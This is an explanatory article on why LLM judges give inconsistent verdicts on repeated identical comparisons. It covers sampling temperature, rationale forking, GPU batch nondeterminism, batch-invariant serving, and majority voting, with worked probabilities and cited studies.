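# Sampling variance and repeated-query inconsistency in LLM judges

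## Why a judge can give two verdicts on the same comparison

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates the outputs of other language models. A researcher or developer gives it a question, two answers and an instruction to pick the better one, and the judge chooses the first, the second or a tie. The same judge can receive the same text twice and give different verdicts. One cause is sampling variance. A language model draws each word of its reply at random from a set of weighted options, so two replies to the same prompt can differ. Small differences in a server's arithmetic can also change the verdict, even at settings that should remove randomness.

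Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, credits the popularity of LLM judges to Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the MT-Bench benchmark in 2023 and reported that GPT-4's preferences matched those of human raters more than 80% of the time. In pairwise judging, each comparison consists of one prompt and two fixed answers, shown to the judge in a specified order, and the judge's output is its verdict.

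Leaderboards turn many verdicts into a ranking. Arena-Hard, for example, has 500 prompts from users of the website Chatbot Arena. Every candidate model answers all 500, and a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, an early version of GPT-4. A win counts as one point, a tie as half a point and a loss as zero, and the average over all prompts is the candidate's win rate. AlpacaEval 2 works the same way with 805 prompts and a different reference model. According to Ayyagari, a standard leaderboard evaluates each prompt once.

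Judges also produce training data. A developer samples two answers to a prompt, asks a judge which is better, and stores the winner as "chosen" and the loser as "rejected". Preference training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen one and less likely to write answers like the rejected one. Some methods train the model on these pairs directly, while others first use them to train a separate reward model that scores answers. If the judge had given the opposite verdict, the two labels would have been reversed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, names both rankings and reward models as reasons to ask whether a judge would repeat its verdict. Ayyagari found that verdicts changed at rates between 0.13% and 9.7%, depending heavily on the judge.

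### Drawing a verdict from probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The temperature T is a setting that rescales the logits before the softmax, as ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* explains. With z(i) for the logit of token i, the probability of drawing that token is

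P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary.

Suppose that a judge must reply with a single token, A for the first answer or B for the second, and that the logit of A is larger than the logit of B by a gap d. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z(A)/T) leaves

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

With a gap of 1, the judge picks A with probability 0.73 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature raises that to 0.88, and the probability goes towards 1 as the temperature falls to zero. The size of the gap matters as much as the temperature does:

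| Temperature | P(A) for d = 0.1 | P(A) for d = 1 | P(A) for d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.88 | above 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

A temperature of exactly zero would require dividing by zero, so software uses greedy decoding instead, in which the model always takes the token with the highest logit. The verdict then depends only on the sign of d. If d is very close to zero, a rounding difference on the server can reverse the sign and change the verdict.

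The verdict probability is the chance that one call to a given judge on a given comparison returns a given verdict. Yagubyan formalizes this by defining a judge call as a random mapping from the question, the two answers, the prompt template and the judge's settings to an output. A single call is one draw from that mapping, so it does not reveal whether the verdict it returned had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

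Greedy decoding also hides the probability, since it returns the same token in both cases. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how much information this loses by comparing the most probable judgment with a probability-weighted average of all possible judgments. The average agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 settings. Part of the advantage came from ties, which the most probable judgment produced more often and which earned only half a point. But breaking ties raises the score only if the less probable judgments favor the response humans preferred more than half the time.

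### Judges that write a rationale first

Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, used both one-word verdicts and reasoned verdicts, for which the judge could write up to 8,192 tokens. A judge that reasons first samples hundreds of tokens before its verdict, and each becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next. If a rationale has 300 tokens and each has only a 1% chance of differing from the most likely choice, the chance that all 300 match it is about 5%, so two sampled rationales are seldom identical.

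The verdict probability of such a judge is an average over everything it might have written. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, give the formula for a judge that checks steps in mathematical solutions, and it carries over directly to comparisons. With x for the prompt, c for a rationale and v for a verdict,

P(v | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(v | x, c)

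where the sum runs over all possible rationales. Each rationale contributes the chance that the judge writes it, multiplied by the chance that it leads to the verdict v.

Suppose a judge compares a thorough answer with a short one. In 60% of calls, its rationale opens with a remark on completeness, and the thorough answer then wins with probability 0.99. In the other 40%, the rationale opens with a remark on clarity, and the thorough answer wins with probability 0.02. Overall, the thorough answer wins with probability 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.60. The final token is nearly certain in every call once the rationale is written, yet two independent calls would disagree 48% of the time.

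*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) describes a judge that was nearly certain of its verdict by the time it wrote it. The judge checked claims against evidence and chose among four labels, and the required format put a reasoning field before the verdict. Over 279 responses, the first token of the verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998, because the reasoning had already determined the verdict. When a different provider served the same model with the same prompts under greedy decoding, 22% of the verdicts changed, so the probability of the verdict token was a poor guide to the stability of the whole reply.

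Wang and colleagues found the same narrowing in pairwise judging. When GPT-4o chose between two answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the standard deviation of its verdict distribution averaged 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it wrote a short explanation before the verdict, the average fell to 0.002. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model committing to one line of reasoning. They produced each explanation by greedy decoding, so their figures describe the spread after a single rationale. A judge can have almost no spread after one rationale and still reach the opposite verdict after another.

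Two rationales may first differ by only one token and still lead to different verdicts. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for single tokens that change the outcome of a text. They went through one GPT-3.5 reply token by token, substituted other likely tokens, and let the model complete the text many times from each point. On one trivia question, the model's most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until the 34th token, when the probability shifted sharply to Mia Sara, which was wrong. Some of these forking tokens were words with obvious content, such as a year, while others were punctuation marks or a choice between "that" and "who". GPT-3.5 is an old model and the seven tasks did not include judging, so the work shows that a single token can change an outcome but does not measure how often this decides a judge's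 verdict.

Forking also means that greedy decoding may not return the verdict a judge gives most often under sampling. For example, suppose a rationale can begin with "Both" (probability 0.40), "Answer" (0.35) or "The" (0.25), and that "Both" leads to a verdict for B while the other two lead to a verdict for A. Under sampling, the judge picks A in 60% of calls, but greedy decoding always starts with "Both" and so picks B.

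*SLMJury* used a temperature of 0.6 for models that always reason before they reply, because they could not produce valid outputs under greedy decoding. Sampling makes these models' verdicts vary, and only repeated calls can estimate the probability of each verdict. Ye and colleagues estimated such probabilities by sampling ten rationales for each of 1,152 solution steps and adding up the probabilities of each verdict. The spread of the resulting distribution helped to predict when the judge was wrong, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure that used the average probability of the tokens in the replies scored 0.41.

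### Two measures of instability

Suppose we call a judge many times on one comparison. The minority share is the fraction of calls that did not return the most common verdict. The disagreement rate is the chance that two independent calls return different verdicts. Yagubyan reports the minority share and Ayyagari reports the disagreement rate, but both call it the "flip rate".

If the judge never declares a tie and picks answer A over answer B with probability p, the minority share is min(p, 1 − p). Two independent calls disagree when one returns A and the other returns B. This can happen in two orders, each with probability p(1 − p), so the disagreement rate is 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.8, the minority share is 20% and the disagreement rate is 32%.

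| Verdict probability p | Minority share | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% |

For a single two-way comparison, the minority share and the disagreement rate determine each other, since a minority share of m gives a disagreement rate of 2m(1 − m). This isn't true of their averages over a benchmark, because the formula is not linear. For example, an average minority share of 10% is compatible with different average disagreement rates. If every comparison has a minority share of exactly 10%, the average disagreement rate is 18%. If half the comparisons have a minority share of 20% and the rest never change, it is 16%. If one in five has a minority share of 50% and the rest never change, it is 10%. In general, the average disagreement rate equals 2M(1 − M) minus twice the variance of the minority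 shares, where M is their average. If a paper publishes only M, readers can calculate only a range for the average disagreement rate. Yagubyan's average of 13.6% would correspond to a rate between 13.6% and 23.5% if all verdicts were two-way.

Ties complicate the conversion further. With three possible verdicts, the minority share is one minus the largest of the three probabilities, and the disagreement rate is one minus the sum of their squares. A judge that returns its three verdicts with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a minority share of 40% and a disagreement rate of 56%. The minority share can exceed 50%, which is impossible with two verdicts, and it reached 56% on one of Yagubyan's questions. Ayyagari counts a change from a win to a tie the same as a change from a win to a loss, so the disagreement rate does not measure how far a verdict moved.

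A small number of calls biases the minority share downward but does not bias the fraction of disagreeing pairs. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a minority share of about 38% on average, below the true 50%, because chance usually puts one side ahead. The fraction of disagreeing pairs among the same tosses averages 50%, which is the correct value. The two measures also differ within a single series. Eight verdicts for A and two for B give a minority share of 20%, while 16 of the 45 possible pairs, or 36%, disagree.

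Ayyagari also counts wavering comparisons, where at least one of ten calls gave a different verdict. This count grows with the number of calls. If the judge gives one verdict with probability p = 0.95, the comparison wavers in 40% of ten-call series and 92% of fifty-call series, though the judge is equally stable in both.

### Instability, error and position bias

A judge's verdict can be unstable, wrong, or dependent on the order of the answers, and these are three different problems. For example, a question asks how many days February had in 2024. Answer X says 29, because 2024 was a leap year. Answer Y is longer and more polished, but says 28. Three imaginary judges each see the two answers 100 times with X first and 100 times with Y first.

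| Judge | Verdicts for X when X comes first | Verdicts for X when Y comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Stable but wrong | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Position-biased | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The unstable judge changes its verdict from call to call, whichever answer comes first. The stable but wrong judge always picks Y for its polish, so repeating the query never exposes the mistake. Position bias is a systematic preference for the answer in one slot. The position-biased judge in the table always picks the first answer, so it looks stable until someone swaps the answers.

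In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) call a judge reliable if its judgments stay the same over repeated evaluations, so a reliable judge can be consistently wrong. They add that fixing the random seed only repeats a single draw. The same verdict will appear on every run, even when most other seeds would have produced the opposite.

A judge that changes its verdict is not necessarily making a mistake, because two equally good answers have no correct winner. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) apply this idea using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. The model gives each text a strength and sets the probability that one text beats another to 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in strength. The same formula gives the probability of sampling one of two tokens at a temperature of 1, with a gap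 in logits in place of the gap in quality. When two texts are close in strength, each wins about half the time, so Brocai and Becker treat changes of verdict on them as expected noise. A change on a pair with a large gap is evidence of a real error. However, a judge's logit gap need not follow the gap in quality. The judge can strongly favor one of two equal answers, or split almost evenly between a good answer and a bad one.

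Real judges mix instability with position bias, so a simple swap test can't show which one changed the verdict. The unstable judge in the table has no position bias, yet it will prefer different answers 48% of the time if a researcher calls it once in each order. Pure sampling noise would favour the first and second slots equally often among the inconsistent pairs, so the direction of the changes helps to separate the two causes. Brocai and Becker called GPT-5.4-mini once in each order on pairs of school texts, and it changed its preferred text on 20% of them. In 97% of those cases it had picked the first slot both times, which points to position bias. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano changed its preferred text on 22% of pairs and had picked the first slot both times in 61% of those cases, so chance may account for much more of its inconsistency.

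Repeated calls in each order separate the causes more clearly. *Language Model Council* (2024) used ten calls per order and scored repeatability and positional consistency separately, but half of the ten calls used a slightly reworded prompt, so its repeatability score partly reflects sensitivity to wording. Ayyagari made ten identical calls in each order on 80 prompts. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the disagreement rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same candidate won overall in every run. The constant winner is better evidence against position bias than the similar rates, because a position-biased judge can also have equal rates, as the one in the table does with zero in both orders. However, one of the two candidates was clearly the stronger model, and Ayyagari concedes that a closer contest might have revealed an effect of order.

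When the answer order is shuffled on every call, the disagreement rate reflects both sampling randomness and position bias. Suppose a judge picks answer X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Two calls disagree 18% of the time if X is first in both and 48% if it is second in both, an average of 33%. With a random order on every call, the overall probability of picking X is 0.75, and the disagreement rate rises to 37.5%. For a judge that always picks the answer in the same position, the rate rises from 0% to 50%. Yagubyan randomised the order across the fifty calls on each question, and one of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Some of the instability in that experiment may therefore come from position bias.

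## The view that fixed settings are enough

The simplest way to keep a verdict from changing is to stop sampling it at random. A developer picks one model version, records the prompt and every setting, and uses greedy decoding. Each comparison then needs only one call. If this works as intended, anyone with access to the same model can rerun the evaluation and get the same verdicts, and a developer who disputes a result can read the exact rationale behind it.

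Repeatable verdicts also make it easier to test changes to the judge. Suppose a developer rewrites one sentence of the judge's instructions and the verdict on a comparison changes. If the judge samples its replies and returns its usual verdict 80% of the time, two calls with the old instructions would disagree 32% of the time, so the different verdict is weak evidence that the new sentence mattered. If the judge is deterministic, the new sentence must have changed the verdict.

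*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured how much temperature affects a judge that scores one response at a time. The judge scored each of 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The mean of the five scores ranked the responses equally well at every temperature, correlating at about 0.88 with their known levels of sycophancy. But a user who calls the judge only once can't average the scores, so the lower spread at temperature zero matters more.

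Many evaluations follow this approach at least in part. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) used temperature zero for all but one of its judge tests to make them as repeatable as possible. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) graded sixteen models with Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero and published the judge's exact version name. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a "frozen" judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to grade financial models built by AI agents, and got nearly the same ranking when they replaced it with GPT-5.6-sol. Leaderboards also typically make one call per prompt, though a single call is repeatable only if the other settings make it so.

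An alternative to greedy decoding is to fix the random seed, the starting value for the generator that produces the random numbers used in sampling. Two generators with the same seed draw the same sequence of tokens if the probabilities and the sampling procedure also match. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) demonstrates this with four tokens that have probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. A sampler can draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick the third token if the number falls between 0.30 and 0.60. If the draw is 0.5999 and a small error moves the upper boundary to 0.5998, the sampler picks the fourth token even with the same seed. Greedy decoding and fixed seeds therefore both give repeatable output only if the model computes the same logits each time.

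### Why the same prompt can produce different logits

Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, 1230 + 4 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

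Each logit depends on very many of these additions, which a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, divides among many cores. ICLR Blogposts describe an older explanation for varying outputs, in which the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that this does not happen when language models generate text, because the operations involved do not add numbers in order of arrival. When a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, it produces exactly the same result every time.

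The order of the additions depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. A large batch has enough work for each core to compute whole sums. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then add up their partial results. Splitting the sum changes the rounding, even though the judge's prompt is the same. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, which the user cannot see or control.

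Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on a server running the open-source serving program SGLang changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school math problems. They explain that serving programs choose among several routines for the same calculation based on the number of tokens in a batch, and that these routines can round differently. Many servers also save their work on a prompt and reuse it when the same text arrives again, which changes how they group the additions. Repeating a comparison to test a judge's consistency may therefore change the arithmetic.

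Rounding differences matter only where two tokens are nearly tied, but switching from one to the other can change the rest of the reply. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) describes a small Qwen model with greedy decoding that correctly answered 26 to a math problem in three separate runs. When Rane let the server reuse stored prompt computations, the reply matched the earlier ones for the first 46% of its characters, then included one extra word and ended with the answer 13.

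Across 3,380 questions in Rane's tests, restarting the server changed the text of 24.56% of replies but changed whether the answer was correct in only 1.38%. Sending the same questions in a different order changed 29.00% of the texts and 1.72% of the outcomes. When Rane switched on serving features that should not affect the output, the 10% of questions with the closest token choices accounted for 70% of the changed outcomes. Longer replies were more vulnerable because each additional token is another chance for the model to choose a different one. Rane tested answers to questions rather than verdicts, but a judge that writes a rationale has the same problem.

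*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges comparing the safety of two answers sometimes changed their votes at temperature zero, and attributed this partly to nearly equal logits for the two choices.

A quick test can miss inconsistency. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt with greedy decoding alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of 8 produced a different reply, starting at the 58th token, so testing only the other four conditions would have made the output look stable. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) used a single run for each condition after a check on one task gave identical outputs twice. The full experiment happened to contain 180 pairs of identical prompts, of which only 100 gave identical outputs.

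### Which causes apply to commercial services

Mixture-of-experts models may have additional sources of variation. These models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference could send the token to a different one. Batch size can also determine which routine computes the experts' outputs. Xin and colleagues found that this made no difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where 18 routines gave results identical to those of a fixed one. If a service limits how many tokens each expert accepts, other users' tokens could also push the judge's tokens to different experts. It is conjecture that this affects the verdicts of commercial judges.

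Hardware and number formats can also affect outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that outputs changed with the number and version of GPUs and with the batch size. Rane stored some of the model's intermediate results in a less precise 8-bit format, which changed 3.36% of outcomes but moved overall accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. A provider that made the same switch without renaming the model could change individual verdicts with little effect on benchmark scores. This may be one reason 22% of verdicts changed in Xu's experiment when a different provider served the same judge.

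Researchers have shown that batches, hardware and number formats affect outputs on servers they control. For commercial services, they have shown that outputs vary but usually cannot establish why. Thinking Machines Lab argues that changing load is the main reason for variation at nearly all services, and the mechanism should apply to any service that batches requests in the usual way. However, the lab's own experiments used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

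*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell from outside a hosted service why its replies differ. The researchers sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed at temperature 1.0, and none of four comparable pairs of replies matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Batching could explain the difference, but the hosted service may also have ignored the seed. Its replies did not include the identifier that some providers use to mark a change in their systems.

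Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five commercially hosted models ten times each on eight tasks, using settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave consistent outputs on every task. The gap between the best and worst performance possible, given the variation in the answers, was up to 70%. Both figures are the largest across all models and tasks, so they don't describe a typical case. Atıl and colleagues speculate that the variation may come from the services combining several users' jobs.

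They also distinguish agreement on the full text from agreement on the extracted answer. The same distinction applies to judges. For a leaderboard, a second run only has to give the same verdict, but an auditor who wants to check the judge's reasoning also needs the same rationale.

### An audit of a safety-evaluation tool

A developer may not have fixed the settings. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) audited aisev, an open-source tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute for testing the safety of AI systems. The tool asks a language model to grade each output as a pass or a fail, and such verdicts can determine whether a developer releases a system. Tamba found that the tool did not set a temperature or a seed when it called the grader, so the provider used its default temperature of 1.0 without notifying the user.

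Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some items near the pass/fail boundary disagreed up to about 50% of the time, which is about the maximum possible with two verdicts. A safety report based on one run would have shown such an item as a pass or a fail, with no sign that the result was close to a coin toss.

Tamba then tested whether setting the temperature to zero would solve the problem. The full experiment used 690 calls and covered two providers, three tiers of model and five sampling configurations. Temperature zero reduced the number of changes, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when Tamba set top_k to 1, which limits the model to the most probable token. This result makes it unlikely that the service was treating zero as a very low temperature and still sampling occasionally. If the provider applied the top_k setting, no random choice remained and the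 computation itself must have varied.

Seven borderline items are enough to show that temperature zero does not guarantee a repeatable grade, but they are too few and too unusual to show how often ordinary verdicts change. Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report, alongside the scores, how much the grader disagrees with itself. Measuring this requires repeated calls, at least on a sample of items, so a developer who does this gives up part of the savings that make fixed settings attractive.

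### Fixing the order of the arithmetic

Batch-invariant inference removes the influence of other users' requests. *CoRun* (2026) defines a routine as batch-invariant if a request receives the same output regardless of its position in the batch and what else the batch contains. This is a stronger requirement than producing the same output when the same batch is run twice.

To achieve batch invariance, engineers make the software add each request's numbers in the same order every time. Thinking Machines Lab identifies three operations that need care: normalization (which rescales the network's intermediate values), matrix multiplication, and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). For attention, ordinary software may divide 1,000 stored tokens into four groups of 250 when the batch is small and divide them differently when it is large. The batch-invariant version always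 uses a fixed group size, such as three groups of 256 with the remaining 232 tokens in a fourth, so the partial sums are the same under any load.

Thinking Machines Lab tested its batch-invariant software by asking Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. With ordinary software, the model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant software, all 1,000 replies were identical.

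Rane later found the same result over a wider range of prompts and serving features. In the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another open-source serving program, restarting the server or reordering the requests changed no tokens on 3,380 questions. Seven features that speed up the server, including the reuse of stored computations, also left every reply unchanged. The 8-bit format still changed 3.91% of outcomes because it alters the precision of the numbers rather than the order of the additions.

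The slowdown varies widely. The first version from Thinking Machines Lab took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and an improved attention routine reduced this to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that in services with many users, a single request for deterministic output forces its whole batch to use the slower routines. In its test, one such request cut the batch's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why engineers mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

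Newer systems try to keep the faster routines. *Detent*, built by Xin and colleagues, fixes the values that the software would otherwise take from the batch when choosing a routine. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary routines and runs them on batches of a fixed shape.

| Method | Test | Cost compared with standard serving |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant version, Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 2.1 times the total time, later 1.6 |
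| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, Rane | Qwen3 4B, one GPU | About 4% slower |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, *BlockLock* | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | More than 2 times the latency |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times the latency per token |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, Xin and colleagues | Same as above | 1.59 to 6.34 times the latency per token |
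| Detent, Xin and colleagues | Same as above | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency per token |
| Fixed batch shape, *BlockLock* | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency |

The tests used different models, hardware and workloads, so the figures cannot be used to rank the methods. Rane's 4% comes from a small model on a shared GPU and is described as only indicative. On several GPUs, the deterministic modes must also keep constant how the GPUs combine their results, which may account for some of the higher overheads. An evaluation that runs overnight can tolerate more latency than a chatbot, but the computing time still costs money. If deterministic serving halves the number of verdicts per hour, it doubles the cost of each verdict.

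Exact repetition makes it easier for an auditor to detect changes to a system. In Rane's experiment, pairs of identical runs with ordinary serving differed on 25 to 62 of the 3,380 questions. An auditor comparing one original run with one rerun could not tell whether 60 changed outcomes were normal variation or a sign of tampering. With batch-invariant serving, the expected number is zero, so even one changed outcome is evidence that the system was altered.

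This holds only if the auditor reproduces the rest of the setup. Thinking Machines Lab warns that results may differ on a different GPU or software version. *CoRun* describes Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, a method that extends the guarantee to different numbers of GPUs. Developers still need to record their hardware, software and number formats along with the prompt and the model.

### Models that do not accept the settings

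Some models that developers might use as judges do not allow greedy decoding. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) repeated a counting test on ten models, nine of which had no temperature control. Tamba reports that Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. OpenAI's reasoning models generally do not accept sampling settings either, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user-made table on OpenAI's developer forum.

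Services handle the missing setting differently. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on the same forum, users report an error message that the model does not support the parameter. OpenRouter, which provides access to models from many developers, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 will ignore a temperature setting. Silently ignoring the setting is riskier for an evaluation than returning an error, because an old script that sets the temperature to zero will keep running while the judge samples its replies.

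Some models restrict temperature only partly. According to the user-made table, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only if the user sets its reasoning effort to "none", so a developer can't set the temperature and also have the judge reason. The financial text benchmark reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects a temperature of zero. Greedy decoding may not work even when a model accepts it, as with the reasoning models in *SLMJury*.

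These limits affect evaluations that already describe their judges as fixed. Claude Opus 4.8 has no temperature setting, so the frozen judge used by Lu and colleagues can have a fixed version and fixed instructions but not greedy decoding. The financial text benchmark used the same model to grade four of its twenty systems. Other judges regraded a sample of 100 answers and agreed with the original grades 89% to 94% of the time, but agreement between different models doesn't show that any of them would repeat its own verdict.

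Fixing the version has limits too. OpenAI's developer guide says requests for "gpt-5.6" go to gpt-5.6-sol, so a developer who records only the shorter name has not identified the model. A full version name helps only while the provider keeps the model running. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on April 1, 2027, less than seventeen months after the date in its name. After that, nobody will be able to use OpenAI's service to rerun an evaluation that had this model as a judge.

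A developer can avoid these restrictions by running an open-weight judge on a private server. The developer can keep the model file indefinitely, choose greedy decoding and use batch-invariant software. The case for fixed settings is strongest in this setup, but the setup excludes judges available only through a company's service.

### Repeating an error

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's objection to fixed seeds also applies to greedy decoding, because a rerun repeats the verdict whether it is right or wrong. Perfect agreement between runs could make a wrong verdict look more trustworthy than it is.

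Supporters of fixed settings can reply that a repeatable error is easier to investigate. Suppose a judge prefers a long, incorrect answer to a short, correct one. A developer can shorten the incorrect answer without changing its meaning, run the comparison again and see whether the verdict changes. With a sampled judge, the same test requires many calls. If shortening the answer reduced its chance of winning from 80% to 60%, the developer would need about 80 calls per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

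This is a good reason to use a deterministic judge for debugging. However, any edit to the text changes the logits slightly, even one that should be irrelevant, such as replacing a word with a synonym. On a near tie, that can reverse the verdict. The developer then knows that the edit caused the change, but not whether length was the reason, and has to try several similar edits to find out. The developer also has to know that the verdict was wrong, which requires a human label or another independent check.

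## The view that the same judge should vote several times

With greedy decoding or a fixed seed, a judge returns only one of the many replies it could produce. Supporters of repeated voting argue that one reply can't represent the judge's opinion, which they see as the distribution of verdicts it would give over many calls. They call the judge several times on the same comparison at a temperature above zero and combine the results, usually by taking the most common verdict.

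The method is older than its use in judging. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, in which a model answers a question several times, writing out its reasoning each time, and the most common answer is chosen. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) calls this the default way to combine sampled answers without labels. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's Gemini Ultra answered each question of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, 32 times. G-Eval, an early judging method from 2023, applied the idea to scores. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that G-Eval sampled GPT-4 twenty times at a temperature of 1 and weighted the resulting scores by their probabilities.

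Voting can reverse the greedy verdict. In the earlier example of a rationale that opens with "Both", greedy decoding always picks B, although 60% of sampled calls pick A. A majority vote over eleven sampled calls picks A 75% of the time, and more votes raise that percentage.

A judge that replies with a single token can't produce this reversal. The token with the larger logit has the higher probability at every temperature, so a large enough sample has the same winner as one greedy call. Voting adds only an estimate of how strongly the judge prefers that winner. For a judge that reasons first, the temperature affects how often each rationale appears, so it can change which verdict is most common. The distribution of verdicts therefore depends partly on a setting the developer chose, which weakens the claim that it is the judge's real opinion.

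### How votes add up

Suppose that a judge never declares a tie, that its calls are independent, and that each returns the more common verdict with probability p. For an odd number of votes n, the majority returns that verdict with probability

M(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls out of n. With three votes, the more common verdict wins if all three calls return it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.8, this gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

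| Verdict probability p | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 57.5% | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| 0.6 | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 0.7 | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 0.8 | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 99.1% | above 99.9% |

Voting is most needed on close comparisons, but those also take the most votes. If the judge gives its more common verdict with probability p on each query, the number of votes needed for that verdict to have a 95% chance of winning is roughly 2.7 × p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)². Seven votes are enough for p = 0.8, but p = 0.6 requires about 65 and p = 0.55 about 270. For comparisons this close, the split may be more useful to a developer than the winner. Even ten identical verdicts out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with p as low as 0.74.

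An even number of votes wastes a call. With two votes and a coin toss to settle disagreements, the more common verdict wins with probability p² + p(1 − p), which equals p, the same as with one vote. Four votes likewise do no better than three. If the judge can also declare a tie, three votes may produce no majority. A judge that returns its three verdicts with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives three different verdicts in 14% of three-call series, so the developer needs a rule for these cases.

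The formula also assumes that p is the same on every call. If the developer always shows the answers in the same order, the votes settle on the judge's usual verdict for that order, including any position bias. Showing each order in half of the calls avoids this.

To measure how quickly a majority settles on real comparisons, Yagubyan drew random subsets of the 50 calls on each question and checked how often a subset's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single call matched 86.6% of the time, three calls about 90%, eleven 95% and twenty 97%.

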